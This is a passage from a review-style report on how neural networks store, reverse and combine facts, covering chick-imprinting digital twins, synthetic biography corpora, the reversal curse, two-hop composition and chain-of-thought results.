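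Freezing the weights during testing is another simplification. Pak and colleagues justify it by the critical period for imprinting, after which chicks stop learning about their object. But chicks keep getting experience during testing. In Wood's experiment, the original object returned to the screen for 40 minutes after each 20-minute test trial. Freezing makes a network's test easier to interpret than an animal's, but it rules out further learning, which may affect the animal's behaviour.

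The chicks and the networks differ most in their starting point, because evolution and activity before hatching have already shaped a chick's brain. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tried to simulate part of that early development. They generated up to 160,000 images of retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks, and trained transformers on these images with the time-based method.

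The transformers trained on the waves developed three features of newborn visual systems. Early layers represented lines at similar angles in similar ways, while later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour and drew on wider areas of the image. The untrained transformers had none of these features. Transformers trained on the same waves in scrambled order also lacked them, so the effect depended on smooth change over time. The study examined the networks' internal organization, and it is not yet known whether training on waves would make a network behave more like a chick in the chamber.

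### The empiricist reading and the nativist reply

Empiricists hold that perceptual abilities come mainly from experience, while nativists hold that animals are born with much of the necessary structure. Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains contain machinery for recognizing objects across changes of view. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now say this conclusion needs revision. They argue that there is no need to assume innate features for recognizing objects, because general-purpose networks can learn the task from the images available to a chick. On their account, the innate part is a general ability to learn from changes over time.

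In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood extends this argument to other abilities. He describes his laboratory's networks as blank slates and reports that virtual fish controlled by such networks learned to swim in groups without innate social knowledge. His colleague Samantha Wood (2026) makes a more qualified claim in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*. She attributes such abilities to flexible, general-purpose networks combined with structured bodies suited to particular tasks. Some of the structure that nativists place in the brain may therefore be in the body.

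The digital twins weaken the nativist argument that a newborn's experience is too poor to learn from. But showing that a network can learn something from certain images does not establish that chicks learn it the same way. Chicks may start with an advantage that the networks lack. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes research which found that newborn chicks and turtles have many interacting inborn biases. The embodied tests are also consistent with such an advantage. Agents with identical architectures, raised in the same simple room, developed widely different behaviour, while most chicks ended up alike. Pak and colleagues suggest that biological development limits the possible outcomes.

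Retinal waves are hard to count as evidence for either side. The 2026 study argues that, given these waves, genes need not have a central role in organizing the visual system. A nativist can reply that the waves come from the animal's own retina, before it has seen anything. An animal that generates its own training data has inherited useful structure, even if its brain must still learn from those data.

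The strongest evidence for the nativists comes from chicks that waited where an object had disappeared, even though objects in their world always reappeared from behind the other screen. Wood and colleagues, including the nativist Elizabeth Spelke, describe object permanence as an inductive bias, a tendency that leads a learner to conclusions beyond its data and also limits what it can learn. They suggest that the bias comes from retinal waves and a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, and that a critical period then protects it from change.

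A digital twin of that experiment could test this explanation. Researchers could train one group of networks on simulated waves, limit how much their weights can change afterwards, and train them in the unnatural world alongside networks that start from random weights. If only the first group kept predicting that objects stay where they disappeared, early experience followed by a critical period would be enough to produce the chicks' behaviour. If both groups learned the unnatural rule, the chicks' resistance would have to come from something these networks lack.

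## Invented biographies: when a stored fact can be used

The agents in the simulated chick chamber may have had visual features that distinguished the two objects but been unable to act on those features. Language models can similarly store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using a designed corpus about 100,000 invented people.

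### The corpus and the test

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program picks the first five independently at random, from lists that include 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 companies. The employer determines the sixth. Names are therefore unrelated to the attributes, and a network can reliably give Anya Briar Forger's birth city only if it has stored that fact.

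The program then writes a biography of six sentences, one for each attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version of the corpus, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, an existing language model, write more natural biographies from the same facts, to check that their results did not depend on the templates.

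Training has two stages. In pretraining, a transformer starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the biographies of all 100,000 people. In fine-tuning, the same network trains further on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 of these people. In the transfer test, it answers the same six questions about the other 50,000, and only exact matches count as correct. It was trained on their biographies but not on questions about them, so it cannot succeed by recalling answers from fine-tuning.

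### One biography or five

When each person had only one biography, the network memorized the text. Given a biography up to the start of an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token with over 99% accuracy. During fine-tuning, it also learned the answers for the first 50,000 people almost perfectly, but its accuracy on questions about the others averaged 9.7%.

Even this low average overstates what the network could do. More than half of it comes from birth dates, which always came straight after the name and on which the network scored 33%. Always answering "New York" for the employer's city would be right 13.7% of the time. A network with those two scores and no other correct answers would average 7.8%.

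Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, and the average rose to 96.6%. Either kind of variety helped by itself. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and one wording with the sentences in five orders gave 70%. Shuffling a single biography once lowered the score to 4.4%, probably because no attribute then regularly followed the name.

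More training did not make up for the lack of variety. A network with 682 million weights failed in the same way after going through the single biographies 1,350 times. Fine-tuning had not simply erased the facts either, because a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them did only slightly better.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the training data from the start, the network answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. It learned the question-and-answer pairs first, then the biographies of the same people, and only later extended this to everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers before the textbook.

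A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), also uses the corpus to compare how many bits of biographical information different architectures can store.

### Where a fact attaches to a name

To find out why rewording helps, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the pretrained networks and trained probes on the internal activity just before each attribute. In the network trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the network trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly at the earliest position, before any had appeared in the text.

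The first network had tied the employer to the whole passage before it. In effect, it had stored that a person with this birth date, from this city, with this degree from this university, works for this company. A question gives only the name, which is not enough to retrieve the employer. The second network had tied each attribute directly to the name. Another probe, given only the name, confirmed this because its accuracy rose and fell with the question-answering scores across versions of the corpus. The same kind of probe failed on the network with single biographies, so the probes were not supplying the facts themselves.

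Reading in both directions does not remove the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network similar to BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on either side. The network answered questions well only when the attribute was a single word or several independent words, like the month, day and year of a birth date. If the hidden word is "Bellevue" and the next word is "WA", the state is a better clue than the person's name, so the network learns to connect the city with the state.

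Both versions of the corpus produce a kind of lookup table, one indexed by passage and the other by name. The network has to retrieve an invented person's birth city from memory, since no rule could yield it. But the network learned the procedure for answering questions from 50,000 people and applied it to 50,000 others, which is a modest form of abstraction as this report defines it.

The network also generalized in how it stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", who had five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the network only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had only the same single biography. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the original people's attributes were now tied more directly to their names. The network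 had extended a way of storing facts from one group to another, but only between texts of similar form. Adding general text from a collection called WikiBook did not have this effect.

### Retrieving, classifying and comparing

The simplest way to use a stored fact is to answer a question in the words of a biography. In a companion paper, the part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested slightly harder uses. Their networks had been trained on varied biographies and could state almost anyone's birth date or field of study.

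Networks had trouble retrieving part of a fact. A network that gave a full birth date correctly could fail when asked for the year alone, which comes last in the American format. The order of facts also mattered. If the biographies always named the employer before its city, the network could give both in that order but did much worse when it had to give the city first.

Classification and comparison require a judgement about the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li asked networks whether a person's birth month was even, which of two people was born in a later month, and which of two people had studied the "luckier" field, according to an arbitrary ranking of the 100 fields. They trained the networks on such questions about some people and tested them on others. One group was trained to answer directly. Another was trained on examples that gave the relevant fact before the answer, such as "October" before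 "Yes", and could write the fact out during the test.

| Question | People in training | Baseline | Direct answer | Fact written out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose field is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

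The judgement itself was easy. With 10,000 people in training, the network wrote out the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and guessed in the remaining cases, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.955,

which is close to the observed 94.2%. The hard part was retrieving the month and judging it in a single step. Practice with written-out facts barely improved direct answers: on the luckier field, they rose from 53.9% to 55.0%. In a larger experiment, even 2.5 million training examples left direct comparison of fields close to guessing.

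These networks may have learned little about evenness in general, since a table of the twelve months, all of which occurred in training, would be enough. The test measures whether a network can apply such a table to a fact stored in its weights. The difficulty mostly disappears once the month is in the text, because the network can then use it from context. The next section covers the related problem of chaining two stored facts.

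The last task was a reverse search, in which Allen-Zhu and Li listed all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy stayed near zero for people left out of the question training, even when the biographies were varied and questions were mixed in from the start. It improved only when the pretraining text put some attributes before the name, which meant the network no longer had to reverse the order.

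### The same tasks on GPT-4

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried these tasks on the 2023 version of GPT-4. They used about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies and made sure that it could state the birth dates 99% of the time. When it had to say directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference reflects the amount of relevant training data. However, people born within one decade also have closer birth dates, so a rough sense of when someone lived would help less.

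Searching backwards was harder still. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could supply the next one 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding verse in the Bible by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting that verse. Writing out the birth dates first likewise corrected its mistakes in comparing them.

Allen-Zhu and Li present these checks as illustrations, because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. Their most recent examples, from GPT-4 and Llama-3, date from May 2024, so they cannot show how well current frontier models do. A model can avoid much of the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, as GPT-4 did with the Bible. A fair test of newer models would therefore need to separate direct answers from those that follow written reasoning.

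### The reversal curse

At almost the same time, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the failure to search backwards, which is now known by the paper's title. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on invented statements, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third set gave facts in both orders, so that a model could learn that such statements are reversible.

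GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, answered 96.7% of questions correctly when it had learned the description first and had to supply the name, and 50.0% when it had learned the name first and had to supply the description. When the questions reversed the learned order, its scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Changing the training settings, enlarging the dataset and using other model sizes made no difference.

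Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and because its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

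GPT-4 easily reversed a statement when it was in the prompt. The reversal curse is therefore a failure of in-weights learning and does not show that a model lacks the rule for reversing statements. The failure also occurred in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, which were trained from scratch, so it cannot be a side effect of fine-tuning a model on a few odd facts.

A valid test has to ask for the inverse relation. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies that Bob's wife is Alice, but not that Bob's husband is Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point by pairing each relation R with its inverse R⁻¹. A test that only swaps the names may instead measure whether the model wrongly infers the same relation in reverse. The distinction matters for abstraction because a learner that associates two names in both directions can produce the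 right name without using the relation between them.

### What the cures add

The simplest remedy is to train the model on the missing order too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping chosen parts such as names in their original order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They explain that most facts are rare, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens may contain many of them in only one order.

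Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks. Both models learned names followed by descriptions, then had to give the name from the description. GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

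*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated what such methods teach. One experiment used a designed corpus of 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Transformers were trained from scratch on 19,800 of these facts in both directions and on the other 200 in the forward direction only, then tested on the reverse of those 200. Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to 0%, even though the corpus contained, on average, 990 facts per relation in both directions. A model trained to fill in masked words scored 100%, and one trained to predict the next token after seeing a masked copy of the sentence scored 99.5%.

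Both successful methods sometimes hide A, the first entity in a forward statement, so the network has to predict it from the relation and B. The reverse question requires almost exactly the same prediction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to 0%. The networks trained with A sometimes hidden generalized to some extent, because they still had to apply a link learned in the forward wording to the reverse wording, but they did not derive the backward link from the forward one.

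The networks' internal activity fits this reading. The patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably store the two separately, though they acknowledge that a linear probe would miss a more complex connection. Their results also qualify Allen-Zhu and Li's doubts about bidirectional models, because a pretrained BERT scored 86.4% on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data after training with masked words.

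The remedy that comes closest to making a model derive the reverse of a fact is to add training sentences that carry no information. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained models on forward facts and statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A pretrained model with a billion parameters then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone.

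Their explanation depends on which solution gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours when several fit the data. A simplified case with one couple shows the idea. Let the forward fact set the weight from Alice to Bob at 1, and let the identity sentences set the weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob at 1. The weight from Bob back to Alice, x, is free. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which tends to be low when the rows and columns repeat one another). For these four weights the norm is

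√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

The norm equals 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the backward link. Without the identity sentences, only the forward weight is fixed. The norm is then smallest when the other three weights are zero, so the solution has no backward link, which is the reversal curse.

The proof assumes that the network already represents the reverse relation as the exact opposite of the forward one, with "wife" as the reverse of "husband". The identity sentences then create a backward link between the two names, which is consistent with an associative explanation. The evidence for a rule would be stronger if a network reversed the relations that have a known inverse without wrongly reversing the others.

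### How facts enter the weights

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biography corpus to track learning during training. They define knowledge as stored information that does not depend on the form in which it appeared, and memorization as storage tied to particular training texts. To separate the two, they held some of each person's templates out of training and tested the network on new biographies written with those templates. They also calculated the lowest error possible for a network that had learned how common each attribute value was but nothing about individuals. This error equals the entropy of the values, the measure of variety used earlier for the ducklings' objects. For 200 equally common cities, it is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

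The network learned in three phases. It quickly learned which values were common, which brought its error down to this baseline. The error then stayed level for a long time before the network began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The network kept changing during the plateau, even though its score did not. To predict a birth city from a name, the network has to attend to the name, and Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to names increased during this phase. When they trained a new network from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those from a network that had already passed the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Until attention connects the attribute with the name, errors in predicting the attribute have little effect on what the network stores about that name.

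This partly explains why including celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus helped the model use facts about the other people. If some people appear more often than others, the network learns the attention patterns it needs sooner and can then use them for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making the frequencies uneven, although too much imbalance slowed later learning. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better still. The attention patterns are the general part of what the network learns, because they work for any name, but it still stores each fact separately.

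The same generality has a drawback. As soon as the network began to learn facts about individuals, it also began giving confident wrong answers about people absent from its training data, though with less confidence than for people in it. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the network's knowledge of the original ones, before it had learned much about the new. Repeating some of the original biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns remained stable throughout, so the damage probably occurred in the layers that store the facts. Fine-tuning on people from the original corpus caused no such loss, which suggests that Allen-Zhu and Li's test, where all the people had appeared in pretraining, largely avoids this problem.

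### Inferring which fact is wanted

In all these experiments the question specified the attribute. A prompt can also leave it implicit. After "Niagara Falls, Canada" and "Colosseum, Italy", a reader who sees "Parthenon" will supply "Greece" rather than a date of construction. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, tested whether pretraining on facts is enough for a model to make this kind of inference. They used abstract symbols in place of biographies, with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute. A long string of filler symbols separated each subject from its attribute, and the statistical pattern of the filler indicated the type. The test removed the filler and showed only pairs of subjects and attributes, so the model had to infer the type from the examples.

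A two-layer transformer learned the facts in pretraining but scored almost zero on the pairs. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs involving half the subjects. It also succeeded with the other half, which it had never seen in this format. Fine-tuning it on sequences with one to five filler symbols, too few to identify the type reliably, also enabled it to succeed on pairs with no filler symbols.

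Vasudeva and colleagues say the network gained a new "access mechanism" for facts it already had. The mechanism retrieves stored facts, but it also involves abstraction, because the network identifies what several pairs have in common and applies it to a subject outside the fine-tuning set. They found a compact code inside the network for the shared attribute type, which became more distinct as the number of examples increased. The fine-tuning data covered all eight attribute types, so the transfer was to new subjects, not to a new type of attribute.

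## Combining facts that were only seen apart

Many questions depend on two stored facts rather than one. Suppose a network has learned from separate sentences that Cleo's doctor is Ben and that Ben's birthplace is Lima. To name the birthplace of Cleo's doctor straight away, it has to find Ben in its weights and then use Ben to find Lima. Researchers call this two-hop composition, and they call Ben the bridge entity. The rule is

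(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⇒ (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h is the starting entity, b the bridge, t the answer, and r₁ and r₂ the two relations.

### Practised and unpractised facts

In these experiments, the designed corpus contains all the single facts, but it includes combined facts built from only some of them. Suppose Ben is both Ana's teacher and Cleo's doctor, and the corpus includes two combined facts: the birthplace of Ana's teacher is Lima, and the favourite sport of Cleo's doctor is judo. The four single facts behind these statements are then "practised". Asking for the birthplace of Cleo's doctor is an in-distribution test because it requires a new combination of practised facts.

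The corpus also states that Dora's coach is Ben and that Ben's pet is a parrot, but only as single facts. Asking for the pet of Dora's coach is an out-of-distribution test, because neither fact was part of a combination in training. The network has learned both facts and was trained on combined questions about other people's pets. If it has learned a general rule for combining facts, it should answer "a parrot".

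### Composition arrives late and stays partial

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities at random, for 40,000 in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all of these single facts and on 273,600 combined facts. The combined facts used only 95% of the single facts, with 7.2 combined facts for every single fact used. The model saw the other 5%, about one per entity, only as single facts.

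After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of the training items right, but its best score so far on new combinations of practised facts was 9.2%. Accuracy on these new combinations kept rising and was nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, a delayed generalization known as grokking. Stopping at 14,000 steps would have suggested that the network could do little more than memorize. On combinations of unpractised facts, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

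The network generalized sooner when the ratio of combined to single facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the amount. Each practised fact can be followed by about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of all possible combinations and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%, however many entities there are. The design therefore leaves open whether the network is responding to the ratio or to this coverage.

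To explain the delay, Wang and colleagues compare how much each solution has to store. A network that memorizes everything needs 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combined ones. A network that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Networks learn to memorize sooner, but training gradually favours the more compact solution, partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that penalizes large weights. Stronger weight decay did make networks generalize sooner.

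### Why the second step needs its own copy

A transformer passes information through its layers once, from bottom to top. Wang and colleagues traced the two steps by replacing the network's internal activity at one point with activity from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. They also translated the activity at each layer into the word it most favoured. In the trained network, the lower layers found the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers combined it with the second relation to find the answer.

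The upper layers cannot retrieve facts stored in the lower layers, so any fact used in the second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Training encourages this second copy only for facts that occur as second steps in the combined training items. On this account, the network has stored the fact that Ben has a parrot, but in layers that have already run by the time Ben is identified.

Comparison tests the explanation because it also uses two facts, but neither is needed to find the other. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values on 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a network to classify one entity's value as lower than, equal to or higher than another's. They left 10% of the facts unpractised. The network again generalized only after long training, but it now succeeded with unpractised facts too. It retrieved both values at the same time in its lower layers and compared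 them in higher ones, so one copy of each fact was enough.

In a harder version, the researchers left out the values of the unpractised entities and supplied only some comparisons between them and other entities. The network had to compare two such entities through others whose values it had learned, and it scored 99.3%. It had inferred most of the missing values, although its training did not require this. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, scored no more than 37.3% with the facts in their prompts, where chance was 33.3%. The comparison is uneven because the small network had trained at length on these facts, while the large models had them only in their prompts.

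### A missing rule or a missing copy

The network's score of zero when combining two unpractised facts has two possible explanations. It may have learned only a procedure tied to the facts it practised, not a general rule for combining facts. Or it may have learned the rule but lack the second fact in the layers where the rule requires it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated them by varying the two steps independently in the same kind of fact world. The table illustrates their four test types with the example above. It also gives results for a "looped" network, whose upper four layers share weights with its lower four.

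| Question | First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Cleo's doctor | Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Birthplace of Dora's coach | Unpractised | Practised | Partial success, later in training | 97% |
| Pet of Ana's teacher | Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Pet of Dora's coach | Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

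The standard network could use an unpractised fact as the first step in its reasoning but not as the last, which suggests that not all of its procedure is tied to practised facts. Further evidence comes from transplanting the internal representation of the bridge entity from one fact into a question that reaches the same entity by another route. Late in training, these transplants increasingly worked even when they came from unpractised facts, so the lower layers were representing the bridge entity in a form that the upper layers could use.

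Zhang and colleagues then continued training only the upper layers of a trained network on the unpractised single facts. They supplied these facts as internal activity, the form in which the upper layers would receive them during a two-step question. Performance improved substantially on both of the failing test types. Because this training included no combined questions, the improvement favours the explanation that the upper layers had lacked their own copies of the facts. A sharper test would be to retrain on half of the unpractised facts and test the other half. If missing copies are the only problem, only the retrained half should improve.

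The looped network doesn't need a second copy because both steps use the same weights. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights allowed some generalization to unpractised facts, though it came much more slowly. In the later study, sharing weights also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. Its representation at layer 5 had a similarity of 0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1, to its representation when read as input, compared with almost exactly zero in the standard network.

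Storage may not be the only obstacle, however. A looped network based on the newer Llama design scored 83% when only the second fact was unpractised and 54% when both were. With sentences derived from Wikidata, a public database, the two looped designs scored 74% to 79% on the first test and 62% to 66% on the second. If a missing copy were the only obstacle and looping fully fixed it, these scores should have matched those for practised facts.

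Identity sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which helped models reverse facts, have a counterpart for combining them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that training a network to map each bridge entity to itself enables two-step composition on out-of-distribution cases in synthetic worlds. Without this training, the network can learn the two facts using unrelated internal features for the same entity, and then it can't use the answer to the first step to start the second. The identity statements add no combined facts, so this result also suggests that the network fails because it lacks a connection between its facts, not because it lacks examples of the rule.

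Together, the experiments show that the standard network has learned something more general than a list of combined answers. But by the operational test of abstraction, its rule is only partly general, because it carries over to new combinations and to unpractised first facts but not to unpractised second facts.

### Writing the intermediate step down

If a network writes "Ben" before it answers, the name becomes part of its input. The second lookup can then start in the lowest layers, where all the individual facts are available. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. If the missing copy is the problem, writing the bridge down should solve it without changing the architecture.

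Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tested this with 12-layer transformers trained from scratch. They held out entire entities, rather than single facts, from the combined training items. All 1,000 entities appeared in single facts, but the combined training items used only 90% of them, and the out-of-distribution test used the other 10%. The ratio of combined to single facts ranged from 3.6 to 12.6. Some networks learned to answer directly, while others learned to write the intermediate facts first. At the highest ratio, they scored as follows on the held-out entities.

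| Task | Direct answer | Steps written first |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities by value | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four entities by value | 4% | 83% |
| Compose two facts | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Writing out the steps helped most on composition, where the networks that did so generalized well within 3,000 training steps. They had seen written solutions only for other entities, so they had learned a procedure they could apply to new ones. Comparison improved little because networks that answered directly already did well.

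Writing down the intermediate results helps only if the network can carry out each remaining step. In the last task, the networks wrote the correct lists of candidates for the two conditions 93% of the time but almost never identified the entity that appeared in both lists.

Pengmei and colleagues described how accuracy on held-out entities grew with the curve

accuracy(t) = L / [1 + exp(−k(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))],

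where t is the number of training steps, L the final accuracy, k the steepness of the rise, and t₀ the point at which accuracy reaches half its final level. For sorting three entities with written steps, t₀ fell from 86,000 to 55,000 training steps as the ratio of combined to single facts rose from 3.6 to 12.6. With five entities, it fell from 200,000 to 118,000. The higher figure coincides with the end of training, so the final accuracy of 74% that the curve gives for that case is an extrapolation.

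Partway through training, networks often answered comparison and sorting questions correctly after writing steps that were wrong or out of order. The gap between correct answers and correct steps was larger for harder tasks and closed with further training. Early in learning, the networks evidently reached these answers in some other way, so the written steps were a poor guide to how.

### Longer problems

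Writing out intermediate steps helps models less, and can do harm, when a problem needs many steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared deep tasks, which need many steps, with broad tasks, which include many different problems of the same size. They generated 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", together with formal proofs. They fine-tuned existing language models to judge whether each statement was true, either directly or after writing a proof. For each type of problem, they trained the models on proofs up to the median length and tested them on problems with longer proofs.

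Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the two broad types of problem, particularly when they were large. Models that answered directly did better on the two narrow types. The difference reached 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights on the deepest type, which concerns fitting pigeons into too few holes. The models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong answers, but on deep problems they often didn't finish and so gave no answer. Because the models were pretrained, the results show only what fine-tuning on proofs adds.

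Tong and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on a simpler task, which was to determine whether one symbol led to another in a set of separate chains, such as A → B → C. Training used symbols that were close together in a chain, and the test used symbols further apart. The accuracy of direct answers fell in inverse proportion to the square of the number of chains, while a network that first listed a whole chain kept its accuracy. Longer chains, however, favored direct answers. Doubling the network's width, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each symbol, doubled the length of chain it could handle with direct answers. With written lists, the length grew only by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), because the relevant symbol became harder to pick out from a longer list.

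The wrong pairs in this task always came from two different chains, so a network could succeed by learning which symbols belong together, without learning their order. The experiment gives evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of long written lists, but it does not test whether the network can infer an order.

### Two-hop tests on larger models

The small networks in these experiments learned strings of arbitrary symbols. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar test in English on larger, pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They fine-tuned the models on the single facts for every triplet, and on questions that combined those facts for 450 of them. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and usually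 answered the combined questions correctly if they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer directly. This failure became known as the two-hop curse, after the paper's original title.

The training mixture may have contributed. Each practised triplet provided one combined fact for two single ones, a ratio of 0.5, far below the 7.2 that eventually produced generalization in the small network. Memorizing the combined answers would have taken little extra storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn the two-step procedure.

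Balesni and colleagues also tested a simple version of the storage explanation by training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. This did not help, so having the facts in the right order is not enough. The form in which the first step delivers the bridge may also matter. They suggest that a model learns to represent the spouse as a word to produce, which may not work as the starting point for another lookup.

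The models did better when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting facts. A three-layer transformer trained on the same kind of problem performed at chance for a long time during training, then jumped to 100% accuracy.

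Llama also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of combined questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, compared with about 65% when asked directly about the real entity. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. Based on the four-way test, one possible reason is that ordinary text had already given the model practice in using the fact about who created Scala as a second step, so only the first fact was unpractised.

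Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked inside models of this size after fine-tuning had changed one fact. For instance, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name her country's head of state. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same questions with the original facts. At the point where the model should have represented Japan, its internal activity was no closer to Japan than before the change.

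Shi then inserted the model's own representation of the new entity at that point. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Training the models to form the right representation themselves, with no practice on two-step questions, raised accuracy on the original questions to 62–71%. On the test with fictional people and real entities, the same method raised Llama's score from 17% to 49%.

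These results support the view that the models can combine facts but cannot always connect them, though they fail at a different point than the small networks do. The small network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments found the bridge correctly but could not use an unpractised fact about it. The models in Shi's experiments had already learned the second fact, but fine-tuning did not make them represent the new bridge in a form that the second step could use.

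## Games and maps: learning rules from sequences of moves

The networks in the last two sections learned facts that were written outright in their corpus. A list of moves in a board game, by contrast, doesn't include the position on the board, which determines which moves are legal. A network trained only on the moves has to work out the position or find some substitute for it.

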